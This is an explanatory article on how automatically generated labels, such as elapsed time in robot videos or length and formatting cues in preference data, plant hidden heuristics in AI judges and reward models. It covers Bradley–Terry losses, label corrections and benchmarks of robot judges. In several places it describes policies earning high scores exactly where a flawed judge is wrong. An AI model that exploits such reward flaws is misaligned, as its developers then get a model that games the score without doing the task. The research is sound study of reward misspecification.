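# Hidden heuristics in automatically generated labels for training AI judges

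## How AI judges are trained and where their labels come from

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the behavior of other models or of robots. Developers use judges to grade chatbots' answers, check the steps of a mathematical solution, and estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. They can use the scores to evaluate a system or to train it.

Training an AI judge takes many labeled examples. A label might mark one answer as better than another, a reasoning step as sound, or a video frame as showing a half-finished task. Often a short program or another model assigns these labels by a rule, such as treating later moments in a recording as closer to success. Such rules are right often enough to be useful, but their errors follow a pattern, and a judge trained on the labels can learn that pattern along with the task. A system trained against that judge may then get high scores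 in exactly the cases where the rule is wrong.

### From raw data to a trained policy

Developers start with raw data, such as videos of robots or pairs of answers to the same question. They apply a labeling rule, an automatic procedure that labels the data without a person judging each example. They train the judge on the labeled examples. Then they train a policy, the model or robot controller they want to improve, to earn high scores from the judge.

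In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an AI judge on automatically generated labels and used it to improve a controller for robots that handle objects. They gathered videos from 24 sources, most of them recordings of real robots. From each video they took 11 frames at equal intervals and labeled them in order from 0.0 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1. Each label was based only on the frame's position in the video, without anyone checking how much of the task was done. They used these labels to train a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) to estimate progress from a picture and a description of the task. They then used the estimates as the reward for a controller that had already learned from demonstrations, and its success rate on new simulated tasks rose. People use crude labeling rules like this one because the results can still be useful.

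Few studies follow the whole chain like this, from labels to judge to policy. A judge trained on labels that favor long answers may not favor them itself, and a biased judge does not always produce a biased policy.

### The reward model and its loss

The standard judge for language models is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers use this number as the training signal for a policy. Few people can give an answer a precise score, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reward models therefore learn mostly from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

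To get from comparisons to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, derives the usual loss from it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

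loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that A wins is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. If the label marks A as chosen, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the label marks B as chosen, the loss is about 1.31, and the push on the score difference is some 2.7 times as strong and runs the other way. (Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same results, since only the difference counts.)

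Because this formula has no term for quality, the loss falls whenever the scores predict the labels better, whether the scores track correctness or word count.

Some judges, called process reward models, score each intermediate step of a solution. Others, like the progress estimator Wu and colleagues built, estimate what fraction of a task is complete. Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model to write a comparison of two answers. Scoring each step or frame requires a label for each one, so judges that do this need even more labels.

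### Training a policy against the judge

In reinforcement learning the policy produces responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into territory unlike anything in the judge's training data, where the scores mean little. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and floods of special characters among the results. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. A heavy penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a light one lets it move a long way for a higher score. (The ideal policy under this trade-off has a closed form: the reference policy, with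 each response reweighted by an exponential of its score.)

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a judge. The policy generates N responses, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but the judge still affects the output and can have more influence as N grows.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate judge. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a reference model as the baseline for both. Mathematically, DPO still fits a reward model, but that model exists only in the policy's probabilities. A flaw in the labels therefore affects the policy directly, and developers have no separate judge to test beforehand.

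### Why people do not label everything

The most obvious reason to use AI labels instead of human ones is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a leading language model costs less than a cent. Human labels also take longer to get. Labeling companies typically deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers who need labels for mathematics or programming have to book them weeks ahead.

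Labeling every step of a solution takes more work than labeling the solution as a whole. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI collected 1,085,590 human labels on the steps of 101,599 mathematical solutions and kept about 800,000 after filtering. It first screened the labelers, admitting only those who agreed with its reference labels at least 75% of the time, so even approved labelers could differ from the reference on one step in four. According to *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), manual step labels are reliable but expensive, while cheaper methods infer the quality of a step indirectly from how the solution ends.

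Robot videos pose the same problem frame by frame. A person can see things that a timestamp doesn't capture, such as whether a grip is stable. But *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes dense hand labeling as costly, subjective and hard to scale, especially for long tasks that a robot can complete in several ways. A common compromise is to have people mark a few key moments and have a program fill in the labels for the frames between them.

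The fully automatic substitutes fall roughly into four families. In robotics, the usual substitute is elapsed time. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, trains on expert demonstrations in which frame t of a T-frame recording gets the progress label t/T. For reasoning tasks, the final outcome replaces a check on each step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the common method, in which a model finishes a partial solution N times and the latest step is labeled with the share of attempts that reach the right answer.

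Surface cues, such as length and formatting, are heuristics in a looser sense, because they can enter the labels through annotators' preferences without anyone writing them down as a rule. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set and found that when only one of two responses used list-style formatting, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. A judge could therefore match the label on about two-thirds of such pairs by always choosing the response with the list.

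Synthetic preference pairs come from a model or a fixed recipe. Lambert reports that the training data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, paired replies from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with replies from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, with the larger model's reply marked as the preferred one.

### Random and systematic errors

All of these substitutes produce some wrong labels, and so do people. The harm depends less on the number of errors than on whether they follow a pattern.

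In a hypothetical set of 1,000 preference pairs, the better answer is longer in 800 and the worse answer is longer in the other 200. An error rate of 20% could come from flipping 200 labels at random, or from flipping the label whenever the worse answer is longer.

| | Better answer is longer (800 pairs) | Worse answer is longer (200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 640 right, 160 wrong | 160 right, 40 wrong |
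| Flips that follow length | 800 right, 0 wrong | 0 right, 200 wrong |

In both datasets, 80% of the labels are correct. When the flips are random, the better answer wins 80% of the time whether it is long or short, so length doesn't help predict the label once quality is known. A Bradley–Terry judge that can detect both properties fits these labels best with a score gap of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, in favor of the better answer and no weight on length. The errors make the judge less confident, but it still ranks all 1,000 pairs correctly. When the flips follow length, the longer answer always wins. A judge that only counts words then fits the labels perfectly but is wrong about all 200 pairs in which the worse answer is longer.

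The two judges differ more as the training data grows. Across a million pairs, random label flips leave almost no accidental tilt toward long or short answers, while flips that favor longer answers give the judge more evidence that longer is better.

Experiments with random errors are mostly consistent with this picture. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels differed from their noise-free versions, and the scaling trend from the clean data still held. The fit was slightly looser, which the researchers suspect is because more samples are needed to average out the noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomized growing shares of the training labels and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomized, close to the result with clean labels. It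 was 72.2% with three quarters randomized and 53.2% with all of them randomized.

Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that public preference datasets contain noise whatever the source of the labels, and that the noise typically depends on the example, since complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Such noise need not favor any particular feature, but when it does, even a slight bias survives averaging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which is about human raters under stress, but the arithmetic applies to any source of labels. If a fraction f of the labels comes from a source that shifts the probability of preferring one kind of response by δ, the average shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. For example, if a fifth of the labels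 shift by 15 percentage points, a pair that should be a toss-up, at 0.50, comes out at 0.53. A Bradley–Terry judge that fits this exactly scores the favored response higher by log(0.53/0.47), about 0.12. That is a small difference for one pair, but it can recur wherever the feature appears. The argument is purely analytical, and how large such shifts are in real training data remains an open question.

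As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data as low-noise and high-bias. Human preference data can still contain some bias, however. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two datasets of human preferences and found that the models still learned cues specific to the dataset, such as which language model had written a reply, and relied too heavily on simple features like length on new pairs.

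An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a labeler's errors are random or systematic. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced the human labels on 155,577 comparisons with a language model's labels, which matched the human choice 68% of the time. The other 32% might be scattered disagreements over close calls, which would average out with more data, or they might reflect a steady preference for some style, which more data would reinforce. Some of the mismatches are presumably human mistakes.

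### What makes an assumption hidden

Designers write the labeling rules and often publish them. The assumptions behind the rules are harder to see because they don't appear in the labels. For example, a frame may be labeled 0.5 with no note that this is correct only if the robot worked at a steady pace. Similarly, a preference pair records which reply won, but not the assumption that the larger model's reply is always better.

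Ordinary tests also tend not to reveal the assumption, because the test labels often come from the same rule. In the example of the 1,000 pairs, the word-counting judge would score 100% on a new test set whose labels were also flipped according to length. The judge that learned quality from randomly flipped labels is better, but it would score only about 80% on a new test set with random flips.

Labels for robot progress can also reflect elapsed time. Wu and colleagues report that training cut their progress estimator's average error from 0.378 to 0.302, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the reference values were again positions in the recording, so the lower error shows closer agreement with elapsed time. They call these values proxy labels, and they also tested the estimator by the success of the policies it trained. Zhang and colleagues point out that a benchmark built only from successful demonstrations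 that advance steadily cannot show whether a judge distinguishes progress from elapsed time. Testing this requires recordings in which a robot fails, pauses or undoes its own work.

Some dataset designers look in advance for cues that would give away the label. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a set of preference pairs whose makers planted bugs in computer programs and matched each broken version with a correct one. They stripped out comments that pointed to the error, but this removes only the cues they anticipated. The researchers who trained on the pairs then had a large language model compare the two versions and discarded every pair on which its verdict contradicted the label. This filter removes wrong labels when the model judges the pair correctly, but misses them when the model makes the same mistake.

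## Elapsed time as a label for progress

Most large collections of robot video consist of successful demonstrations, in which a person or a script steers the robot through a task from start to finish. They rarely include progress labels for each frame, so developers often use elapsed time instead.

### From a recording to a training set

In a recording of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. In a 20-second recording at 10 frames per second, frame 50 of 200 gets 0.25 and the last frame gets 1. The developer trains a judge to output each frame's label from the frame, a written instruction such as "fold the shirt" and, often, the frames before it.

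Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, a method for teaching robots new tasks from a description, trained their judge to minimize the squared error

sum over t of (R(frames 1 to t, instruction) − t/T)²,

where R is the judge's score. If the judge gives frame 50 a score of 0.40, that frame adds (0.40 − 0.25)² = 0.0225 to the loss, whatever the picture shows.

The rule is exactly right under ideal conditions. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that receives a reward of −1 for every step before it reaches the goal. If the demonstrator always takes the quickest route, the highest total reward the robot can still get from frame t is −(T − t), so the value of a state depends only on the time left. The argument also requires that a picture identify the stage of the task. These conditions fail when the demonstrator hesitates or when the same view appears at two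 stages of the task.

### Scales, distances and rankings

The ten-step scale that Wu and colleagues used divides every recording into tenths, whatever its length, so one step of 0.1 covers 0.8 seconds of an 8-second clip and 18 seconds of a three-minute one. They trained a second judge on the order of frames alone. It received two frames from one recording in random order and had to pick the one closer to the goal. The training data always marked the later frame as the right choice.

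In simulation, a policy that started at 55.6% success reached 58.9% with rewards from the progress judge and 56.6% with rewards from the frame-order judge. Progress rewards from the same vision-language model without training on time-derived labels left the policy at 54.4%, while the simulator's own reward brought it to 60.7%. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per condition, so gaps of a few points could partly reflect luck in training. The effects were larger on physical robots, where they used the progress scores to choose which rollouts the policy should imitate. Success rose on all four tasks, for instance from 28 to 37 of 60 attempts at opening a drawer.

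Liu and colleagues label pairs of frames with a signed distance. For frames u and v of a T-frame recording, the label is

d = (v − u) / (T − 1).

In a 101-frame recording, going from frame 20 to frame 50 is labeled +0.30, and the reverse order is labeled −0.30. Training favors pairs of frames that are close together because the judge's estimate for two neighboring frames later serves as the reward for the step between them. On ten simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, policies trained on these rewards plus a signal for final success did best on nine. They also beat the simulator's handwritten reward on nine.

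An older method, Rank2Reward, keeps only the order of the frames. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that it learns this order with the Bradley–Terry model and inherits the assumption about time. Ranking does drop part of that assumption, because a long pause changes t/T for every frame in the recording but not their order. It still assumes that a later frame is always better.

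### When the clock and the task disagree

The full rule assumes that progress never falls and rises at an even pace. Slips violate the first assumption, and pauses and retries violate one or both. In *UR-VC*, a method for correcting time-derived labels, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that the rule also makes labels inconsistent between recordings, because people work at different speeds. Suppose two operators each flatten a shirt in 15 seconds, but one then folds it in another 15 seconds while the other takes 45 because of two missed grasps. The same flat shirt is labeled 0.50 in the first recording and 0.25 in the second. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge trained on such labels may fit the difference using texture or arm speed.

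The problem is worse for training methods that use the *change* in progress. Some robot policies learn from advantage labels, which mark the actions that moved the task forward more than others did. To compute the advantage of an action, developers compare progress at its start with progress a fixed number of frames later, called the horizon, H. With time-derived labels the difference is

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T.

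The t cancels, so every action in a recording gets the same advantage.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a real recording in which a robot smooths a garment and then loses its grip, which brings the wrinkles back. The table uses invented numbers for a case like this, with a recording of 34 seconds and a horizon of 1.7 seconds. Its "physical progress" column shows what a careful observer might have written down.

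| Interval | Event | Time-derived label | Change | Physical progress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 to 11.9 s | Robot smooths the cloth | 0.30 to 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.30 to 0.38 | +0.08 |
| 17.0 to 18.7 s | Grip slips, wrinkles return | 0.50 to 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.52 to 0.40 | −0.12 |
| 18.7 to 20.4 s | Arm moves back into place | 0.55 to 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.40 to 0.40 | 0 |

The label gives the slip exactly as much credit as the smoothing. Comparing across recordings doesn't help, because H/T then depends only on the recording's length. In a 17-second recording, the same horizon gives every action an advantage of +0.10, so a developer who marks the highest advantages as good examples selects the fast recordings, including their slips.

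This derivation applies to the raw labels, and a trained judge can do somewhat better. A judge given one frame at a time minimizes its squared error by predicting the average label of frames that look alike. If wrinkled cloth mostly appears early in the training recordings, the score can drop when the wrinkles return. The judge loses this advantage if its input also includes the time. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found this when they gave their judge a position code for every frame. On new demonstrations, the rank correlation between its scores and time rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But it got worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts, and the correlation with the correct order fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They settled on a code for the first frame only.

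### Making failures out of successful video

A judge trained only on successful demonstrations has no training examples in which the progress label falls. The easiest fix is to edit the videos so that the label falls in some of them.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues rewind a demonstration by playing it up to a random frame i and then running it backward for k frames. The labels fall during the backward part at the same rate as they rose. In a 100-frame recording with i = 60 and k = 20, they climb to 0.60 and then drop to 0.40. If the robot has just grasped a cup at frame 60, the edited video appears to show it grasping the cup and then letting go. Without rewinding, the judge's rank correlation on rollouts fell from 0.82 to 0.56, while its correlation on the demonstrations it had trained on stayed at 1.00. The experiment didn't train policies with the weaker judge, so this result applies only to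 the judge itself.

Rewinding teaches the judge that scores can fall, but it shows a lifted cup going back down the same path. A dropped cup instead falls, perhaps rolls, and may land on its side. Liang and colleagues write that a real regression "unfolds forward in time". Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, add that editing can't introduce a failure state absent from the original demonstrations. Some other methods repeat a frame to imitate a pause, and the same objection applies to them.

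The negative distances in TimeRewarder work much like rewinding. Liu and colleagues tested their effect on policies by removing the reversed pairs and training the judge on forward distances alone. Success dropped sharply on two of the tasks, pushing a kettle with a stick and putting a basketball in a basket. Failed grasps are common in both tasks, and the judge trained without negative distances scored these failures as partial success.

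Signed distances still fail when a task passes through the same view twice. Liu and colleagues describe a robot hand that reaches toward a drawer and later pulls back through the same position. The first visit is four steps from the goal and the second is one, but the pictures are identical, so the judge learns the average, 2.5. They suggest showing the judge several past frames, which would separate the two visits but may also make elapsed time easier to infer.

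Another edit is to cut the video short. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to grade a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Almost all of its demonstrations deserved a 5, so it clips some at early, middle and late points while keeping the instruction. A clip of a robot that has picked up a pepper but not yet put it in the pot shows the judge what an unfinished task looks like. But the robot in the clip has made no mistake, so clips teach the judge little about a robot that completes an attempt and gets the task wrong.

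Developers can also keep the video and change the instruction. Zhang, Luo and colleagues pair instructions with unrelated videos and label every frame 0. Lee and colleagues use finer grades. Language models propose other instructions for the same video, and a vision-language model checks the resulting grades. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. Changing the instruction teaches the judge to read it instead of rewarding any competent-looking motion. Liang and colleagues observe that this method doesn't reproduce a common real error, in which the instruction stays the same and the robot puts the object in the wrong place.

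Lee and colleagues measured how much the last two edits help. The numbers are average errors on their 1-to-5 scale, so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | Natural rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or swapped instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The edits cut the error on the whole benchmark by about 40% but made almost no difference on the natural rollouts, which come from a separate collection called RoboArena. Lee and colleagues attribute this to coverage. RoboArena uses a single robot platform, and the training data already included human-scored natural failures from that platform, so the edited videos mainly helped with other robots and scenes. This is plausible, but the rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations and edited examples made by the same procedure as the training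 data, so a judge could also improve there by learning what the edits look like. People checked every test label for wrong grades, but that doesn't rule out this second explanation. Separating the two would require natural failures from the other robots.

### Marking what went wrong in real rollouts

Real failures don't have the artificial look of edited video, but they are hard to score. If a cup slips from the gripper and lands back on the table, few people could say whether the task is now 20% or 35% complete. People can tell that it is less complete than it was a moment earlier, and Nie and colleagues build their labels from such comparisons.

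They mark four kinds of event:

- a stall, where progress stays about level for a while
- a regression with recovery, where the robot loses ground and then regains it
- no further progress, where nothing improves before the recording ends
- an unrecovered regression, where the loss is still there at the end

Each event sets a rule for the order of the judge's scores instead of a target number. After an unrecovered drop, for example, the score should be at least 0.1 below the score just before it. If the judge gives 0.60 before the drop, its score afterward should be at most 0.50. A score of 0.65 exceeds that limit by 0.15 and incurs a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225, while a score of 0.45 incurs none. Successful recordings without such events keep their time-derived labels.

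In a controlled comparison on four simulated tasks, Nie and colleagues trained judges on different labels and then trained policies with each judge. They measured success averaged over all of policy training.

| Labels used in the judge's final training stage | Average success |
|---|---|
| Time only | 19.6% |
| Time plus preferences between successful and failed rollouts | 19.4% |
| Time plus event comparisons | 36.7% |

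A further control used the same mix of recordings as the last row, but without the penalty for the event comparisons. It reached 19.1%, so the gain came from the comparisons, not the change in data. This is some of the clearest evidence that changing the labels affects the policy.

The comparisons don't work well alone. A judge that spent its final training stage on them without time-derived labels got more comparisons right than the other judges, 58.9% on held-out failures, but its scores within a recording varied by only about 0.002 on average, too little to guide a policy. With both kinds of label, the judge got 54.5% right, up from 41.6% with time alone, and kept a usable range of scores. It still got nearly half of them wrong, and its scale still comes from t/T, which assumes progress at an even pace.

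The method also gives up some of the labor savings that made time-derived labels attractive. Nie and colleagues started with about 100,000 recordings, used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to mark events, and had people independently annotate every recording they kept. On the 8,146 recordings from RoboArena, the model and the people agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time. Reviewers examined 1,370 recordings with conflicts or gaps and sided with the human annotation in 1,079 of them and with the model in 230. Adapting the finished judge to a new task takes much less work, about one minute of annotation for five flawed recordings.

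*Grana* (2026) also bases its label on elapsed time, but varies the rate. The label advances 20 times as fast during normal execution as during suboptimal execution, and it resets when the robot loses ground. This removes much of the credit for fumbling, but only if something else has already identified which stretches are normal, suboptimal or regressing.

### Averaging over other recordings

Zhao and colleagues correct the labels without event annotations. Their method, UR-VC, relies on similar states appearing at different times in many recordings. If wrinkled cloth usually appears around 0.40, a label of 0.55 is probably too high for a wrinkled frame.

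For each frame, the method searches every other recording for the most similar frame, as measured by an existing image model. It keeps a match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and the two time-derived labels differ by no more than 0.3. The new label is the average of the matches' labels. Each recording contributes at most one match because neighboring frames share the same timing error, and including several would count that error more than once.

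In the invented cloth example, the frame just before the slip might match frames labeled 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56, which average 0.52. The wrinkled frame after it might match frames labeled 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, which average 0.40. The change over the slip is then −0.12 instead of +0.05.

Averaging removes timing errors that differ from one recording to the next, but it keeps any error that the recordings share. If every operator pauses at the same difficult fold, the pause still counts as progress. The method also works only if pictures that look alike are equally far along, and in the drawer example they aren't. Each correction is limited to 0.3, so if a nearly finished fold labeled 0.90 collapses into a heap, the new label can't go below 0.60.

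On 150 real recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding cloth, 98% of frames had a sufficiently similar picture in another recording. After the correction, 13.4% of frames had a negative advantage, meaning the label fell by more than 0.02 over a horizon of about 1.7 seconds. With raw time-derived labels, no frame can have a negative advantage. However, Zhao and colleagues had no measurements of true progress, so they couldn't check how many of these falls matched a real setback. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, so a judge that only tracked time would agree almost perfectly with them. The correlation is this high partly by design, since the limit keeps every label near its original value, and partly because smooth recordings need little correction.

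Zhao and colleagues then trained one robot policy with advantage labels from the corrected progress scores and one without advantage labels. The training data included 1,795 recordings of the robot recovering from bad cloth states, where the correction should matter most. They tested each policy 30 times on each of six table surfaces.

| Surface | Successes without advantage labels | Successes with corrected labels |
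|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 27 | 29 |
| Beige cloth | 21 | 22 |
| Blue-gray cloth | 15 | 13 |
| Light-yellow cloth | 19 | 27 |
| Light-gray cloth | 23 | 24 |
| Khaki cloth | 26 | 27 |
| Total of 180 | 131 (72.8%) | 142 (78.9%) |

The researchers reasonably call this a positive trend. Eight of the 11 additional successes come from the light-yellow cloth, and on the other five surfaces together the totals are 112 and 115 out of 150. A simple test that treats all the trials as independent gives a p-value of about 0.18, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. Some of it may also come from the training run, since there was one policy per condition. The comparison also leaves out the most informative baseline, a policy trained with advantage labels from uncorrected time, so even a clear gain over the policy without advantage labels would not show that the correction was responsible.

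## Tests of whether robot judges follow the task or elapsed time

A judge trained on time-derived labels may have learned to follow the task, elapsed time or a mix of the two. A common test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it uses only successful recordings.

### Value-order correlation

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced value-order correlation (VOC) in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. VOC is the rank correlation between a judge's scores and the order of the frames in an expert's recording. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that every later frame got a higher score. They wanted a test that was practical to run on hundreds of tasks, and every recording already includes the order of its frames.

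Suppose a judge gives five successive frames the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, so two frames are one place out of order, and

VOC = 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9.

If the robot's grip slipped at the third frame, the dip in the judge's progress score was correct, yet it lowered the judge's value-order correlation (VOC). A program that returns the fraction of time elapsed, t/T, without using the video gets a perfect VOC of 1.

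VOC made more sense in its original setting. Ma and colleagues designed it alongside GVL, a method that shows a vision-language model the frames in shuffled order and asks how complete the task is in each. Because of the shuffling, the model can't rely on elapsed time and must work out the order from the pictures. Other developers later applied VOC to judges that receive the frames in order and can therefore use elapsed time.

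Liang and colleagues included a clock-only program as a control in their tests of 27 judges. Its VOC was 1.000, while the best judge, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5, reached 0.929. The researchers correlated the scores themselves instead of the ranks, which does not change the clock-only program's VOC. The program detected no setbacks because its score never falls.

### RRM-Bench-1K

To test for setbacks directly, Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures came from the policies themselves.

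The labels follow the state of the task. For each task, the researchers listed the units that earn credit, such as a book standing on the shelf. Annotators marked the moments when a robot completed a unit, failed at one or undid one, and a program turned the marks into a progress label over time. In one video, a robot putting books back has completed two of four units when it knocks over the shelf, and the label drops to 0. The researchers plotted nine judges' scores for this video. Five scores fell to 0.05 or below, but two ended higher than before the accident.

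Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, each separate real success from something that usually goes with it:

- motion without effect, as when a robot wipes a table with an empty gripper or presses a switch that does not flip
- a broken constraint, as when a robot neatly places an object in the wrong basket
- an achievement later lost, as with the shelf
- a missing decisive view, where the camera does not show whether the attempt worked

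In the first two suites, a judge should score the failed attempt below a successful one. In the third, the judge's score should fall, and in the fourth, it should abstain or become less certain.

### How often judges detect a setback

Liang and colleagues sampled the labels once per second and kept the 17,381 steps in which the label changed. The label rose in 90.2% of these steps and fell in the other 1,702. A program that always answers "rising" is therefore right more often than any judge they tested.

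A more useful measure is the F1 score for falls. It combines precision, the share of reported falls that are real, with recall, the share of real falls that the judge reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The always-rising program scores 0 on falls and about 0.95 on rises. Its average of 0.474 still beats half of the 18 specialized robot judges that worked from one camera view.

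| Judge | VOC | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | none reported | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
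| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.324 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.202 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are general-purpose models that received each video's frames in order, and the others are specialized robot judges. RoboReward had the fourth-highest VOC among the specialized judges and the lowest F1 on falls. In 52 of the 153 pairs of specialized judges, about a third, the judge with the higher VOC was worse at detecting falls.

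RoboReward's low figure comes partly from its scale, which has only five grades. Its output stayed the same in 73% of the steps, which counts as a miss whether the task advanced or went backward. Most other specialized judges fluctuated instead, and the median one reported a fall in progress in a quarter of the steps in which the task was advancing. The general-purpose models rarely reported a fall when they were given the whole video, and missed at least three-quarters of the real falls.

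Some of the misses result from how the labels are generated. About half of the falls (863) mark the end of a failed attempt. The labeling program grants provisional credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. A judge that gives no credit until the object is in place has none to withdraw, so its unchanged score counts as a miss. Another 704 falls follow a drop or a failed release, which are ordinary setbacks.

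Only 66 falls follow the loss of something already achieved, and they come from seven executions. Robometer detected 55% of them, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. With so few executions, these percentages could change a good deal in a larger sample.

### Elapsed time against task state

A judge may miss a setback for reasons other than following elapsed time, so Liang and colleagues ran a more direct test on 131 executions in which the task label fell at some point or ended short of completion. For each execution, they correlated each judge's scores with elapsed time and with the task label. For 17 of the 27 judges, scores tracked time more closely than the task label on most of the executions. Robometer's scores did so on 75% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39%.

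However, the median difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for every judge. Even in a flawed execution, task progress mostly increases with time, so a judge can follow time more closely and still follow the task.

Playing a recording backward separates task progress from elapsed time more sharply, because the task is undone while time still passes. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 simulated and real tasks, shows a judge whose score rises during reverse playback. The benchmark also includes recordings of robots that make an error and then repair it, try and fail to repair it, or carry on. Judges could score well on forward progress but respond poorly when progress was lost, and even those with good progress estimates struggled to recognize an effective repair.

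Judges also make errors that don't resemble tracking elapsed time. In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on tasks where a single image can't show how far the robot has come. In one video, a robot presses the same button eight times, and the judge gives nearly the same score after every press. A score based only on elapsed time would have risen steadily and been much closer to the robot's actual progress.

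### Whether time-derived labels are the cause

Judges may lean toward elapsed time partly because their labels did, but general-purpose models with no training on robot progress do it too. When Ma and colleagues had vision-language models score frames in order, the scores tended to rise in a straight line however well or badly the robot performed. They hypothesize that these models learn to use frame order as a cue when they train on ordinary video for captioning and question answering.

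GVL shuffles the frames to keep the model from following elapsed time instead of the task. Its prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also includes a warning that the robot may move further from its goal. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results in RRM-Bench-1K suggest how much the input format matters.

| What the model received | Precision on falls | Recall on falls |
|---|---|---|
| All frames in order | 0.688 | 0.196 |
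| All frames shuffled (GVL) | 0.167 | 0.422 |
| Two neighboring frames at a time | 0.287 | 0.384 |

The same model detected twice as many falls with shuffled frames as with ordered ones, but it also raised many more false alarms. Its training was identical in all three rows, so labels can't explain the difference. General-purpose models may still have seen some time-labeled robot video during training, and *Robometer* lists the training data behind GVL as unknown.

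Specialized robot judges do not do worse than general-purpose models across the board, which suggests that time-derived labels are not the main problem. After a robot put an object in the wrong place, Robometer reported a fall in progress 19 percentage points more often than it did overall, while no general-purpose model exceeded its own overall rate by more than 4 points. Dropping an object looks like a setback in almost any video, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks it against the instruction.

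Judges may also make errors because they lack information. *ProgressCompass* had five judges, including Robometer, score 120 episodes twice, once with the overall instruction and once with a description of the current step. The description cut their average errors by 77–82%, with Robometer's falling from 25.4 to 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. However, *ProgressCompass* also placed each estimate within the correct step's share of the task, which limits the error to 20 points in a task with five equal steps. When each step instead started from the judge's own previous estimate, errors fell by 7–70%. The experiment tests whether judges can tell how far a long task has progressed, so it does little to explain why they miss a dropped cup.

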